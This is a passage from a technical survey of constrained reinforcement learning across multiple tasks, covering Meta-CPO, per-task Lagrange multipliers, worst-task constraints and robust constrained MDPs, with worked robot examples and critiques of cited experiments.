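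None of these bounds covers the costs incurred while the agent is still learning a task. Suppose a wrong turn costs 3 and the budget is 1. With the starting policy for ten buildings, the robot's first trip in the tenth has an expected cost of 2.7, but the bounds cover only the policy that CRPO returns after M updates. Other methods try to keep the agent safe throughout learning. Xu and Zhu require every adaptation step to meet the constraints, and *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* describes a mask that makes unsafe actions very unlikely.

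### Khattar and colleagues' experiments

Khattar and colleagues tested the framework in four simulated environments. In each, the agent learned a sequence of tasks and then trained briefly on a test task.

| Environment | Tasks | What differs between tasks | What the constraint limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid | 10 | Which squares are holes | Falls into holes, with a budget of 0.3 |
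| Acrobot, a two-link arm | 50 | Mass and centre of gravity of the links | Swings of either link in a prohibited direction |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | 100 | Target speed | Distance of the head from a set height |
| Humanoid, a walking robot | 250 | Walking direction | Distance of the arm joints from set angles |

The experiments compared the paper's starting policy with four others: a random policy, the policy learned on a single earlier task, and two plain averages of earlier policies, one computed as the tasks arrived and the other all at once at the end. Each method was run ten times on the test task. Training on that task was very short, with 8 updates of five episodes each on Frozen Lake and 5 updates on Acrobot.

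When the tasks differed a lot, Khattar and colleagues' method reached high reward and low constraint violation faster than the others. The policy from a single earlier task earned good reward in Acrobot but failed to meet both constraints. In half-cheetah, with target speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, the single-task policy again earned good reward but was still over the limit after ten updates. Plain averages of earlier policies did badly. This makes sense on Frozen Lake, because a policy trained on one map learns little about squares it seldom visits, and a plain average still gives it full weight there. Khattar and colleagues' method instead weights each earlier policy by how often it visits the square.

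Much of the advantage disappeared when the tasks were similar. On Frozen Lake maps that differed from the first in a single square, the policy from one earlier task and the running average were both competitive. This fits the theory, since there is little to gain from learning a starting policy when any earlier policy is already close. The humanoid tests cannot show whether similarity reduces the advantage, because the appendix gives the same range of walking directions for similar and dissimilar tasks.

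These experiments test how good the starting policy is but not the averaged guarantee, because the plots show reward and cost on the test task, not the violation in each task of the sequence. Testing the concern about unusual tasks would require those per-task violations, preferably for a sequence with one task unlike the rest.

The bounds are also much too loose to predict results at this scale. Frozen Lake has 16 squares and 4 moves. If γ is 0.9 and K_t is 0.1, the single-task bound after 8 updates is 160 at the best learning rate, though the discounted cost can't exceed 10. Lowering the bound to the budget of 0.3 would take about 2.3 million updates per task. The theory is more useful for predicting how the violation changes with M, T and similarity than for predicting its size.

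### Meta-CPO

Constraints can also be added to MAML itself, where tasks arrive in batches. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) describes a method that uses each task's own constraints during training to find safer starting parameters. Cho and Sun (2023) presented an earlier method, Meta-CPO, in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*.

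Both levels of Meta-CPO use constrained policy optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues. CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters and finds the best small step that keeps the approximate cost within budget. In the inner level, the copy for task i has parameters φ, and its next step solves

$$\max_{\phi}\ g_i^\top(\phi-\phi^k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\|\phi-\phi^k\|^2\le\delta,\quad b_i+a_i^\top(\phi-\phi^k)\le 0.$$

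Here φ^k are the current parameters, g_i and a_i are the gradients of reward and cost in task i, b_i is the current cost minus the budget, and δ limits the size of the step. If no step within that limit can meet the budget, CPO only lowers cost, as far as the limit allows. Each copy takes five such steps under its own task's constraint.

The outer level takes a CPO step on the starting parameters θ. Its objective F(θ) is the average reward measure of the adapted copies, and its constraint is G(θ) ≤ 0, where G is their average cost measure. The adapted copies depend on θ, so the gradients of F and G have to pass through the inner steps. Each inner step solves a small optimisation problem, and Cho and Sun use differentiable convex programming to calculate how the solution changes with the problem's inputs.

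The outer problem in Cho and Sun's algorithm has one constraint, on the average cost, which policies outside the intersection of the tasks' constraint sets can also meet. The outer step therefore does not find that intersection, although Cho and Sun describe it as a projection that does, and that so prevents the violations average gradients would cause.

In the hospital and warehouse example, the best speeds of 1 and 3 can serve as limits, with the cost above budget defined as the robot's speed minus the limit. The robot complies in both buildings only at speeds up to 1, but its average cost above budget is at most zero at any speed up to 2.

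The inner steps can repair this if they are large enough. If each step changes the speed by at most 0.1, then from a starting speed of 2, the hospital copy slows to 1.5 after five steps and the warehouse copy speeds up to 2.5. The hospital copy is 0.5 over its limit and the warehouse copy is 0.5 under, so the average excess is zero and the starting speed satisfies the outer constraint. With steps of 0.2, both copies reach their limits and comply. With steps of 0.1, a separate outer constraint for each task would rule out starting speeds above 1.5.

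Ni and Kamgarpour class Meta-CPO among methods that satisfy constraints in expectation during training, which matches the outer step. They also say it guarantees that the adapted policy meets the test task's constraint, but not that the policy is safe while it adapts. The algorithm only partly supports the guarantee for the adapted policy. The inner level aims at each task's own budget, but five small steps may not be enough to reach it, and the linear approximation can be inaccurate.

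The theoretical analysis does not close this gap. Cho and Sun argue that the starting policy's performance never gets worse from one outer update to the next, as long as the inner steps stay within the region where the approximations hold, and they extend the argument to cost. But the argument concerns the mean over tasks, so one task's cost can rise while the average falls. It also assumes that step size is measured by how much the policy's behaviour changes. Cho and Sun used the plain distance between parameters instead to keep the computation manageable, and they acknowledge that this can break the guarantee of steady improvement.

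Their experiments cover three simulated environments. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle and has to stay inside a safe region. Car-Circle-Hazard uses a car and adds hazards, and in Point-Button the robot has to touch the right button and avoid the others. Each outer update used five sampled tasks. The comparison methods separate the effect of the constraint from that of the learned starting policy, with trust region policy optimization (TRPO) as the method that ignores cost:

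| | No cost limit | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | TRPO | CPO |
| Learned starting policy | Meta-TRPO | Meta-CPO |

The test tasks lay outside the training range. In Point-Circle, the circles had a radius of 1.0 to 1.5 in training and 2.0 to 2.5 in testing. In the car environment, the number of hazards rose from three to seven in training to seven to twelve in testing, and the cost limit dropped from 10 to 5. TRPO earned high reward but with large constraint violations, and CPO was unstable in testing. In the car environment, Meta-CPO adapted to the tighter limit and stayed below it, while the other three methods were unstable or failed.

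Meta-CPO's advantage over CPO in these tests suggests that a learned starting policy helps an agent get within a cost limit quickly, even on harder tasks than it trained on. The tests used three random seeds and networks of only 32 and 16 units, so they are weak evidence for larger systems. The plots show the mean and standard error of cost but not the cost on each task, so the agent could have exceeded the limit on a layout with twelve hazards while the mean was under it.

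## A separate constraint for every task

Instead of one outer constraint on the average cost, as in Meta-CPO, a designer can write one constraint per task and adjust a multiplier for each. Zeng and colleagues analyse this approach for N equally weighted tasks and a single task-blind policy. With R_i(π) as the expected reward in task i, their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_i\le R_i(\pi)\le u_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

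Both bounds apply to the task's reward. When cost is defined as the reward a policy fails to collect, the floor ℓ_i acts as a cost budget and the ceiling u_i as a minimum cost. A designer who cares only about safety can disable the ceilings by setting them well above 1/(1 − γ), the maximum discounted reward any policy can collect.

Usually the cost is something other than missing reward. A delivery robot can collect plenty of reward and still hit people, so a floor on its reward does not limit its collisions. The mathematics barely changes in that case. Zeng and colleagues point out that their algorithm, in the version that computes every value exactly, is a special case of a 2020 method by Ding and colleagues for general CMDPs, where the constraints can involve quantities that the objective leaves out. With separate costs and budgets d_i, the Lagrangian is

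$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\frac1N\sum_i R_i(\pi)-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(C_i(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

### The algorithm

With reward bounds, each task has two multipliers, λ_i for its floor and ν_i for its ceiling:

$$L(\pi,\lambda,\nu)=\frac1N\sum_i R_i(\pi)+\sum_i\Big[\lambda_i\big(R_i(\pi)-\ell_i\big)-\nu_i\big(R_i(\pi)-u_i\big)\Big].$$

Collecting the terms in R_i gives task i a total weight of 1/N + λ_i − ν_i. All multipliers start at zero, so training begins with the plain average.

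The policy keeps a score θ(s,a) for every action in every state and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher-scoring actions higher probability. Each iteration has three steps:

1. For each task, compute Q_i(s,a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy.
2. Update the scores: θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + α Σ_i (1/N + λ_i − ν_i) Q_i(s,a).
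3. Update the multipliers: λ_i ← λ_i − η(R_i − ℓ_i) and ν_i ← ν_i + η(R_i − u_i), then move any multiplier that has left the interval from 0 to B back to the nearest end.

The score update is a natural-gradient step, whose size is measured by how far the action probabilities move rather than by how far the scores move, as in an ordinary gradient step. For this kind of policy, the step multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of α times its weighted Q-value and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

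λ_i rises when a task falls below its floor, which gives the task's reward more weight, and ν_i rises when the task goes above its ceiling, which gives its reward less. If ν_i grows beyond 1/N + λ_i, the weight on the task's reward becomes negative and the policy learns to collect less reward in that task. If costs are separate from rewards, the score update uses (1/N)Q_i for reward minus λ_i times a second Q-value for cost, so the algorithm has to estimate two sets of values per task.

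Zeng and colleagues also give a version without a central server. One agent works in each task, updates its own copy of the scores using only that task's term, and averages its scores with those of its neighbours in a network. Each agent keeps the multiplier for its own task, which it can measure. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (2024) studies a similar setting where each participant sees a different cost signal and the shared policy must satisfy all of the constraints.

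### The ten tasks under separate limits

In the ten-task shortcut example, the averaged constraint let the policy take the shortcut every time in task 1. Give each task its own budget of 0.1 instead. The problem becomes

$$\max_{0\le x_i\le 1}\ \tfrac1{10}\big(10x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i\le 0.1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Every shortcut adds reward, so the best policy uses each one as often as the constraints allow, which is with probability 0.1 in every task. The average gain is (1 + 9 × 0.1)/10 = 0.19. Shrinking the averaged budget until task 1 met its constraint gave a gain of only 0.1, because it left the other nine shortcuts unused.

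Taking the shortcut in task 1 with probability x_1 adds 1.0·x_1 to the average reward and λ_1x_1 to the penalty. The optimal policy always takes the shortcut if λ_1 is below 1.0 and never takes it if λ_1 is above 1.0. A probability of 0.1 is optimal only at λ_1 = 1.0. The same reasoning gives a multiplier of 0.1 in each of the other nine tasks. At these multipliers the Lagrangian equals 0.1 × (1.0 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.19 for every policy, so the duality gap is zero.

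The policy has the same cost in task 1 as in every other task, even though task 1's multiplier is ten times as large. A task's multiplier is the rate at which the best average reward grows as that task's budget increases. Raising task 1's budget from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.01 to the average reward, while the same change in another task adds 0.001. Moving 0.01 of budget from another task to task 1 would therefore add 0.009, but separate budgets don't allow this.

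Each task's reward counts for a tenth of the average, so the penalty per unit of cost within a task is ten times its multiplier. This penalty is 10 in task 1 and 1 in each of the others. The averaged constraint applied a single penalty between 1 and 10 to every task, which was too low to keep task 1 within its budget and higher than the other tasks needed.

Reward scale also matters less than under an averaged constraint. If the designer doubles the rewards in task 1, that task's multiplier doubles and the policy still takes the shortcut a tenth of the time.

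The large multiplier takes longer to reach. With the same step size as in the averaged case, each multiplier rises by 0.09 per update while the policy always takes the shortcut. The multipliers for the nine ordinary tasks pass 0.1 after two updates, and the multiplier for task 1 passes 1.0 after twelve. From then on, in every task, the policy takes the shortcut throughout one update in ten and avoids it in the other nine. Its cost averages 0.1 over time but is 0 or 1 at any single update.

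### The Slater margin and the cap on multipliers

The algorithm needs the cap B because an unbounded multiplier would make training unstable. Zeng and colleagues derive the cap from the simultaneous Slater condition on the training tasks, which requires a single policy that satisfies every floor and ceiling by a margin ξ > 0.

Call that policy π̃, and let R* be the best average reward that the constraints allow. At the optimal multipliers no policy has a Lagrangian above R*. Each bracket in the Lagrangian of π̃ is at least ξ(λ_i + ν_i), so

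$$\frac1N\sum_i R_i(\tilde\pi)+\xi\sum_i(\lambda_i^*+\nu_i^*)\le R^*,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \sum_i(\lambda_i^*+\nu_i^*)\le\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)}=B.$$

The last step holds because average reward lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, B is 100 for a margin of 1 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.1. The paper states a bound of B/2 on each multiplier, which does not follow from this argument, but its algorithm uses B. In the ten-task example, a policy that never takes a shortcut has a margin of 0.1 and a gain of 0, so the bound on the sum of the multipliers is 0.19/0.1 = 1.9, which equals their actual sum.

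The argument relies on strong duality, or a zero duality gap. Strong duality is not obvious here because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to a change of variables that explains why it holds. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. Expected cost is the sum of each pair's cost times the time spent there, so it is linear in the occupancy measure, and so is expected reward. A CMDP is therefore a linear programme in these variables.

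### Why the tasks have to share their dynamics

Zeng and colleagues assume that all tasks share the same states and dynamics. Each policy therefore has a single occupancy measure, which determines its reward in every task, so the linear programme covers all tasks at once.

Suppose instead that two buildings each have a left door, a right door and a control panel with a green and a red button. In the first building, the panel is behind the left door and green is correct. In the second, it is behind the right door and red is correct. The robot cannot tell the buildings apart, and at the panel it does not remember which door it used. If it goes left with probability q and presses green with probability g, it succeeds with probability qg in the first building and (1 − q)(1 − g) in the second. If it must succeed equally often in both, its success rate is at most 1/4. A robot that tossed a coin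 before setting out and followed "left, green" on heads and "right, red" on tails would succeed half the time in each.

Gradient methods can also get stuck here. If success in the second building is worth twice as much, "right, red" is the best plan on average. But a policy that starts near "left, green" stays there, because a small change to either choice lowers its reward. Gradient methods don't have this problem when the tasks share dynamics.

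The assumption fits a robot that does different jobs with different rules in one building. It doesn't hold for ten buildings with different floor plans, unless the robot knows which building it is in and the designer makes the building part of the state. The ten tasks then become one large CMDP with ten times as many states, and the results for exact values apply. The theorem for sampled data still doesn't apply as written, because it assumes that the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts, and a robot in one building never reaches another.

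### Convergence rates

When the algorithm can compute every value exactly, its reward shortfall and its total violation both shrink at a rate of 1/√K over K iterations, so halving the error takes four times as many iterations.

Usually the agent has to learn from samples, so the sample-based version keeps a running estimate of each Q_i. In each iteration, the agent takes one step in every task and the algorithm corrects the estimates. It also adjusts the policy and the multipliers, but much more slowly than the estimates. The error shrinks as 1/K^(1/6) over K iterations, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 64 times as many iterations. According to Zeng and colleagues, this matches the best known rate for the same kind of algorithm on a single unconstrained task.

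To gather data on every action, the agent sometimes acts at random, with a probability that also falls as 1/K^(1/6). If the constant factor is 1, the agent acts at random on a tenth of its steps in a run of a million iterations. The constraints apply to the learned policy but not to these random actions, so the agent should train in a simulator.

The error bound also grows with the number of tasks N, in proportion to N^(5/4). Going from ten tasks to a hundred multiplies it by about 18, and at the sample-based rate, returning it to its ten-task level would take some 30 million times as many iterations. Because this is an upper bound, actual training may scale far better. When the algorithm approximates the values with a linear function of chosen features, an error proportional to N times the approximation error remains however long training lasts.

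All of these results are averages over the K policies that training passes through. As printed, the bounds average the policies' violations, so slack in one policy could not offset an excess in another. That seems too strong, because in the shortcut example, natural-gradient steps make the shortcut probability and the multiplier circle around their optimal values. When the probability rises above 0.1, the multiplier increases until the probability drops below 0.1, and then the multiplier falls. Smaller steps slow this circling but don't narrow it. The average over a long run comes out right, but the violations in the high phases don't shrink as K grows.

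The usual proof technique supports a guarantee for a mixture of the K policies. If the designer picks one of them at random for each episode, the expected cost in every task is close to its budget, but the last policy alone may be well over budget in some tasks.

Even with a single multiplier, the cost can exceed its limit during training. In an experiment in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), two agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, grew as the policy used the slack to earn more reward, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, and then fell back below it. With one multiplier per task, tasks can exceed their limits at different times, so some task may be over its limit whenever training stops.

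### Three mazes

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the method with three mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. In each, the agent walks from the top left corner to the top right and has to cross one of four bridges. The cheapest bridge is the first in maze 1, the second in maze 2 and the third in maze 3, and in each maze the other two of these three carry a heavy penalty. The fourth bridge has a moderate penalty everywhere. Rewards grow tenfold from maze to maze: the target is worth 10, 100 and 1,000, the heavy penalty is 5, 50 and 500, the moderate one is 1, 10 and 100, and an ordinary move costs 0.1, 1 and 10. (The figure's caption places the heavy penalties of maze 3 on the second and third bridges, but the text says that the third is best there.)

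Without constraints, maze 3 dominates the average, and the best policy crosses the third bridge in all three mazes. With floors of 5, 50 and 500, Zeng and colleagues report that the best policy switches to the fourth bridge. A rough calculation shows why. If every route takes twenty ordinary moves and we ignore discounting, the totals are:

| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
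| Third bridge | 3 | 30 | 800 | 278 |
| Fourth bridge | 7 | 70 | 700 | 259 |
| Floor | 5 | 50 | 500 | |

The third bridge fails to meet two of the floors, while the fourth meets all three but lowers average reward by about 7%. With these numbers, raising the weight of maze 1 from 1/3 to 5 makes the two bridges equally good. The fourth bridge also has slack, so a policy that crossed the third bridge half the time would meet the floors exactly and average 268. The optimal policy may therefore mix the two bridges, depending on the lengths of the routes.

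In the simulation, the constrained algorithm converged in both reward and violation. Without the floors as constraints, the same algorithm reached a higher average reward but failed to meet the floors. The simulation confirms that the method works on a problem that fits its assumptions, with three tasks, shared dynamics and exact gradients, but it doesn't test the sample-based version.

### Few samples and rare tasks

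Each multiplier depends on its own task's cost estimate, which gets less accurate as a batch is split over more tasks. If the collision rate is 10%, a batch of 1,000 episodes estimates the pooled rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. Split evenly over ten tasks, the same batch estimates each task's rate with a standard error of about three points. With a thousand tasks, each gets a single episode, and the multipliers mostly follow noise. Smaller multiplier updates average out the noise but slow the response to real violations.

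The multiplier for a rare task takes longer to adjust. In the shortcut example, the multiplier for task 1 needs twelve updates before the policy stops taking the shortcut every time. If the task turns up in only one update out of a hundred, that takes about 1,200 updates. Zeng and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling every task in every iteration. In a simulator, a designer can do the same and weight the rewards by how often each task occurs in practice, but on a real robot the rare building may not come up.

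Tasks could also share information about their multipliers. Ma and colleagues use a network to output a multiplier for each state. A network that took a description of the task as input could likewise output a multiplier for each task, so that training in a cluttered corridor in one building would help set the multiplier for a similar corridor in another. The designer would then rely on the network to give different multipliers to tasks that need them.

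### Redundant and conflicting constraints

Constraints also interact because they share a policy. *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares the gradients of different costs, where each gradient is the direction of policy change that increases that cost fastest. Two constraints are redundant if their gradients point almost the same way, and conflicting if they point nearly opposite ways.

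Redundant constraints make the combined penalty rise too quickly. Suppose a task-blind policy behaves alike in ten nearly identical buildings and exceeds the budget in all of them. All ten multipliers rise together, so the total penalty weight on that behaviour grows ten times as fast as it would with one multiplier, and it can overshoot far enough that the policy stops taking useful actions. In principle the multipliers later fall until their sum is no longer excessive, but a policy that has stopped exploring may never relearn those actions.

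Yao and colleagues tested several costs within one task. A simulated car earned reward for driving in a circle, with one cost for crossing a boundary and another for going too fast. A harder version added a cost for going too slowly, which conflicts with the speed limit. Across four training algorithms, adding up all the penalties gave an average reward of 148 with two costs and 22 with three. With three costs, the worst cost averaged 2.9 times its limit. Their method shuffles the constraints, keeps only those whose gradients are neither nearly parallel nor nearly opposite to those already kept, and applies one of those it kept at random. Its reward was 217 with two costs and 197 with three, and with three costs its worst cost was 0.7 times the limit. When they added near-copies of existing limits to a task with a rolling ball, the method of adding up all penalties had trouble learning a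 safe policy.

A similar problem probably arises when the constraints belong to different tasks, but using the filter there carries a risk. For the robot that has to turn left in nine buildings and right in the tenth, the nine left-turn constraints are redundant with one another and conflict with the tenth. The filter therefore keeps the tenth building's constraint only when the shuffle puts it first, which happens one time in ten. It would usually ignore the unusual task, which is the one that separate constraints are meant to protect.

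### Budgets that one policy cannot meet together

The left-or-right example also shows what the algorithm does when no policy satisfies every constraint. A wrong turn costs 3, every budget is 1, and a task-blind robot can meet the budget in any one building but not in all ten. If both turns earn the same reward, all ten multipliers keep rising, and the robot ends up turning left about 63% of the time on average. At that rate, the sum of the multipliers for the nine buildings where left is correct rises exactly as fast as the multiplier for the tenth. The average cost is 1.1 in each of the nine buildings and 1.9 in the tenth, so every building is over budget.

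With the cap, the tenth building's multiplier stops rising once it reaches B, and the robot shifts to turning left two-thirds of the time. The other nine buildings then each have a cost of exactly 1, and the tenth has a cost of 2. A multiplier that stays at its cap is a better sign of incompatible budgets than the number of tasks in compliance, because a designer who sees nine out of ten might attribute the last failure to slow training. The designer can then raise the tenth budget to 2, add an option such as standing still, or let the robot find out which building it is in.

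### Choosing the budgets

With separate constraints, the designer must choose a budget for each task. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, each task's configuration file sets its own safety thresholds. Using the same budget for every task is simpler, and easier to justify if a collision does the same harm in all of them.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, compare the two choices on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments. In three of them a robot runs as fast as it can and pays a cost of 1 for every step over a speed limit. In the other three, Goal, Push and Button, it navigates among obstacles and pays 1 for each collision. The paper mainly concerns learning a hidden safety limit from comparisons between episodes, but it includes a reference algorithm that sees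 the true costs and adjusts one multiplier. Its average returns were:

| Task | Task-specific budget | Return at that budget | Return at a budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d (running) | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid (running) | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 |

Li, Ruan and Geng conclude that a uniform budget of 20 collapses performance on Push and Button, where returns "fell to near zero" for all four methods. That overstates the drop for the reference algorithm, which kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. It also met the budget, with costs of 19.8 and 18.5, so the limit was feasible. One of the other methods had already scored only 1.07 on Push and −2.01 on Button at the looser budgets. In the running tasks, the uniform budget allowed about four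 times the cost, and returns rose by 1% to 7%.

So the same limit can be tight in one task and loose in another. The experiment is weaker evidence about training one agent on many tasks, because each task had its own policy and multiplier. No policy had to balance the demands of two tasks, and none could offset collisions on Button with fewer collisions elsewhere. A single policy might do worse because the tasks compete, or better because obstacle-avoidance skills carry over from Goal to Button.

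Li, Ruan and Geng scale the budgets with difficulty to keep the comparison between algorithms informative, so the looser budgets are also not a measure of acceptable harm. A budget of forty collisions in a 1,000-step episode may separate good algorithms from bad ones, but nobody would accept that many from a robot in a hospital. Budgets set as a fraction of an earlier policy's cost, as in the robot training by Zhang and colleagues, have the same weakness, since the most dangerous tasks get the largest budgets.

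*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* calls a limit hard when the budget equals the lowest cost that any episode can have, which is usually zero. No policy can then stay strictly below the budget, so Slater's condition fails and the formula for B divides by zero. Suitable multipliers may still exist. In the ten-task example with budgets of zero, multipliers of 1.0 for task 1 and 0.1 for the rest are still large enough, but the designer has to find the cap by trial.

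The multipliers can help with the choice once training has settled. A high multiplier means the budget is holding back a lot of reward, and the designer can check whether that reward comes from real work or from a shortcut. Multipliers can be compared between tasks only if the tasks' rewards are on a common scale. In Safety Gymnasium, returns run to thousands for the running robots and to single digits for Button, so in a joint average Button's multiplier would look negligible even if its budget had ruined performance on the task.

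## Constraining the worst task

One multiplier per task is practical for ten buildings but not for a continuum of tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that friction and joint damping vary over continuous ranges, so the family of tasks can be infinite. A delivery robot might meet any friction coefficient between 0.2 and 0.8, and no designer can store a multiplier for every value in that range. The worst-task constraint replaces the whole list with one condition on the largest cost in the family Ω:

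$$\max_{i\in\Omega} C_i(\pi)\le d.$$

### A cost step in the most violated task

The basic algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Sample some tasks from the family, run the current policy in each, and estimate its cost there.
2. Find the task whose cost exceeds its budget by the most. If the excess is larger than a small tolerance, change the policy in the direction that lowers the cost in that task fastest.
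3. If every sampled task is within the tolerance, change the policy to raise the average reward instead.

According to Ni and Kamgarpour, Xu and Zhu use the most violated task in this way to train a starting policy that is safe in every task. The switch between cost steps and reward steps is the same as in CRPO, which Khattar and colleagues use within a single task.

The maximum cost across tasks changes at the same rate as the cost in the worst task, the one where the cost is currently highest. A small step that lowers the cost in that task therefore lowers the maximum, at least until another task becomes the worst. The algorithm needs no multipliers, only a way to find the worst task.

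Suppose the task-aware policy in the ten-task shortcut example starts by always taking the shortcut, and each cost step lowers the shortcut probability in one task by 0.1. The policy then needs nine steps per task, or 90 in all, to reach the budget of 0.1, whereas separate multipliers would act on all ten tasks at once. A task-blind policy needs nine steps in total, because a step that lowers the cost in one task lowers it in all of them.

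Reward steps then raise the shortcut probability in task 1 ten times as fast as in the others, so task 1 goes over budget first. The next cost steps lower its shortcut probability without changing the other nine. After many rounds, all ten probabilities settle near 0.1, the same solution as under separate constraints.

Noise is more of a problem for a maximum than for an average. Suppose the true collision rate is 10% in each of ten buildings, and the robot makes 100 trips in each. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 15%, and with a hundred buildings it will be about 18%. If the budget is 10%, the algorithm keeps taking cost steps even though the policy meets the budget in every building, and the policy becomes more conservative than necessary.

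The sample can also miss the worst task. If the robot is dangerous only in a band covering 1% of the friction range, a random sample of 100 friction values misses the band 37% of the time. The risk is smaller when cost changes gradually with friction, because sampled values near the band will also have raised costs. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee for unseen tasks relies on nearby tasks having similar costs.

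### The simultaneous Slater condition

The algorithm only reaches its reward steps if some policy complies in every task. The simultaneous Slater condition guarantees this with room to spare. It requires a policy π̃ and a margin ξ > 0 such that

$$C_i(\tilde\pi)\le d_i-\xi\quad\text{for every task } i\in\Omega.$$

Even if each task has a safe policy of its own, there may be no single policy that is safe in all of them. One example is the task-blind robot that should turn left in nine buildings and right in the tenth. If it turns left with probability q, its cost is 3(1 − q) in each of the nine buildings and 3q in the tenth, against a budget of 1. The most-violated-task rule always lowers the larger of these costs, so q moves to 1/2 and the cost is 1.5 in every building. The rule never takes a reward step, because some building is always over budget. The average cost of 1.5 is five times the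 0.3 of a robot that always turns left. When no policy complies everywhere, the rule makes the costs equal, even if this means many more collisions in total.

If the budget were exactly 1.5, the robot with q = 1/2 would comply in every building, but any change to q would violate the constraint in at least one building. A larger budget leaves a positive margin, which gives the algorithm a region of compliant policies to move around in and room for error when it has checked only a sample of the tasks.

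In an infinite family, every task can have a positive margin even though no single positive margin holds for all of them, because the margins may shrink towards zero. The condition therefore requires one positive ξ that works for every task.

The range of tasks also determines what a uniformly safe policy can do. Suppose a robot sees obstacles two metres ahead and has to stop before hitting them. With friction coefficient μ, a robot at speed v slides for v²/(2μg) metres, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The robot can drive at up to 2.8 metres per second if the lowest friction in the family is 0.2, but only 1.4 if it is 0.05. A robot that cannot sense the floor has to keep to the limit for the lowest friction, even on dry floors. If the family includes every friction above zero, the robot has to stand still.

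Standing still often satisfies the simultaneous Slater condition, but not when a task starts in danger, such as with a car already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. If the tasks include this one and the budget is below one collision, no policy meets the worst-task constraint, however safe the other tasks are. The designer has to remove the task or raise its budget.

### Robust constrained MDPs

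Another line of research treats the task as the choice of an adversary. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics the agent might face, and assumes that the agent will meet whichever of them are worst for its policy. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that crashes because its battery runs out sooner than it did in the simulator. With P for the dynamics and 𝒫 for the uncertainty set, their problem, rewritten for costs, is

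$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P} R_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P} C_P(\pi)\le d.$$

Each possible set of dynamics is one task, and the constraint applies to the worst task. The objective is the lowest reward across these tasks instead of the average.

The adversary may choose different dynamics for reward and for cost. Suppose a policy earns 4 with no collisions on thick carpet, and earns 10 with two collisions on a polished floor. Its worst-case reward is 4 and its worst-case cost is 2, although neither floor produces both. Taking the two worst cases separately is right for the cost, since the limit has to hold on every floor, but it makes the reward figure pessimistic.

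Taking the worst-case reward and the worst-case cost separately gives a different result from combining reward and cost on each floor and then finding the worst floor. With a budget of 1 and a multiplier of 2, the first method gives 4 − 2(2 − 1) = 2. The second gives 10 − 2(2 − 1) = 8 on the polished floor and 4 − 2(0 − 1) = 6 on the carpet, so the carpet is the worst floor. Because the carpet has no collisions, an algorithm that updated the multiplier from the cost there would lower it, even though the policy is over budget on the polished floor.

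Most of this research uses rectangular uncertainty sets, in which the adversary chooses the next-state probabilities separately for every state and action. This makes the worst case easy to compute one step at a time, but it gives the adversary more freedom than choosing a single task would. Suppose a robot's route has a corner and a ramp. On a slippery floor, the robot averages 0.6 collisions at the corner and 0.1 on the ramp. On a rough floor, it averages 0.1 at the corner and 0.6 on the ramp. Its cost is 0.7 on either floor, within a budget of 1. A rectangular adversary can make the corner slippery and the ramp rough, which raises the cost to 1.2 and exceeds the budget.

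### Why Lagrangian methods have trouble

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that, without constraints, the best worst-case reward in a rectangular set is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first, because the adversary can find the worst probabilities for each state and action independently.

In an ordinary CMDP, reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward. In the robust problem, the reward and cost terms come from different dynamics, so their combination is not the value of any single decision problem. Wang and colleagues also found an example where the occupancy measures that policies produce under their worst-case dynamics do not form a convex set. The usual proof of zero duality gap requires this set to be convex.

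*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that the duality gap can be positive. Its two-state example is equivalent to the following. A robot earns a reward of 1 and causes 1 unit of wear for each step it works, and neither for each step it spends at its dock. While working, it can carry on or try to dock. The adversary chooses the probability that docking succeeds, between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step at the dock, the robot goes back to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

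Let x be the probability that the robot tries to dock at each working step. For reward, the worst case is that docking is easy, and for wear, the worst case is that docking is hard, so

$$R=\frac{2}{1+0.375x},\qquad C=\frac{2}{1+0.125x}.$$

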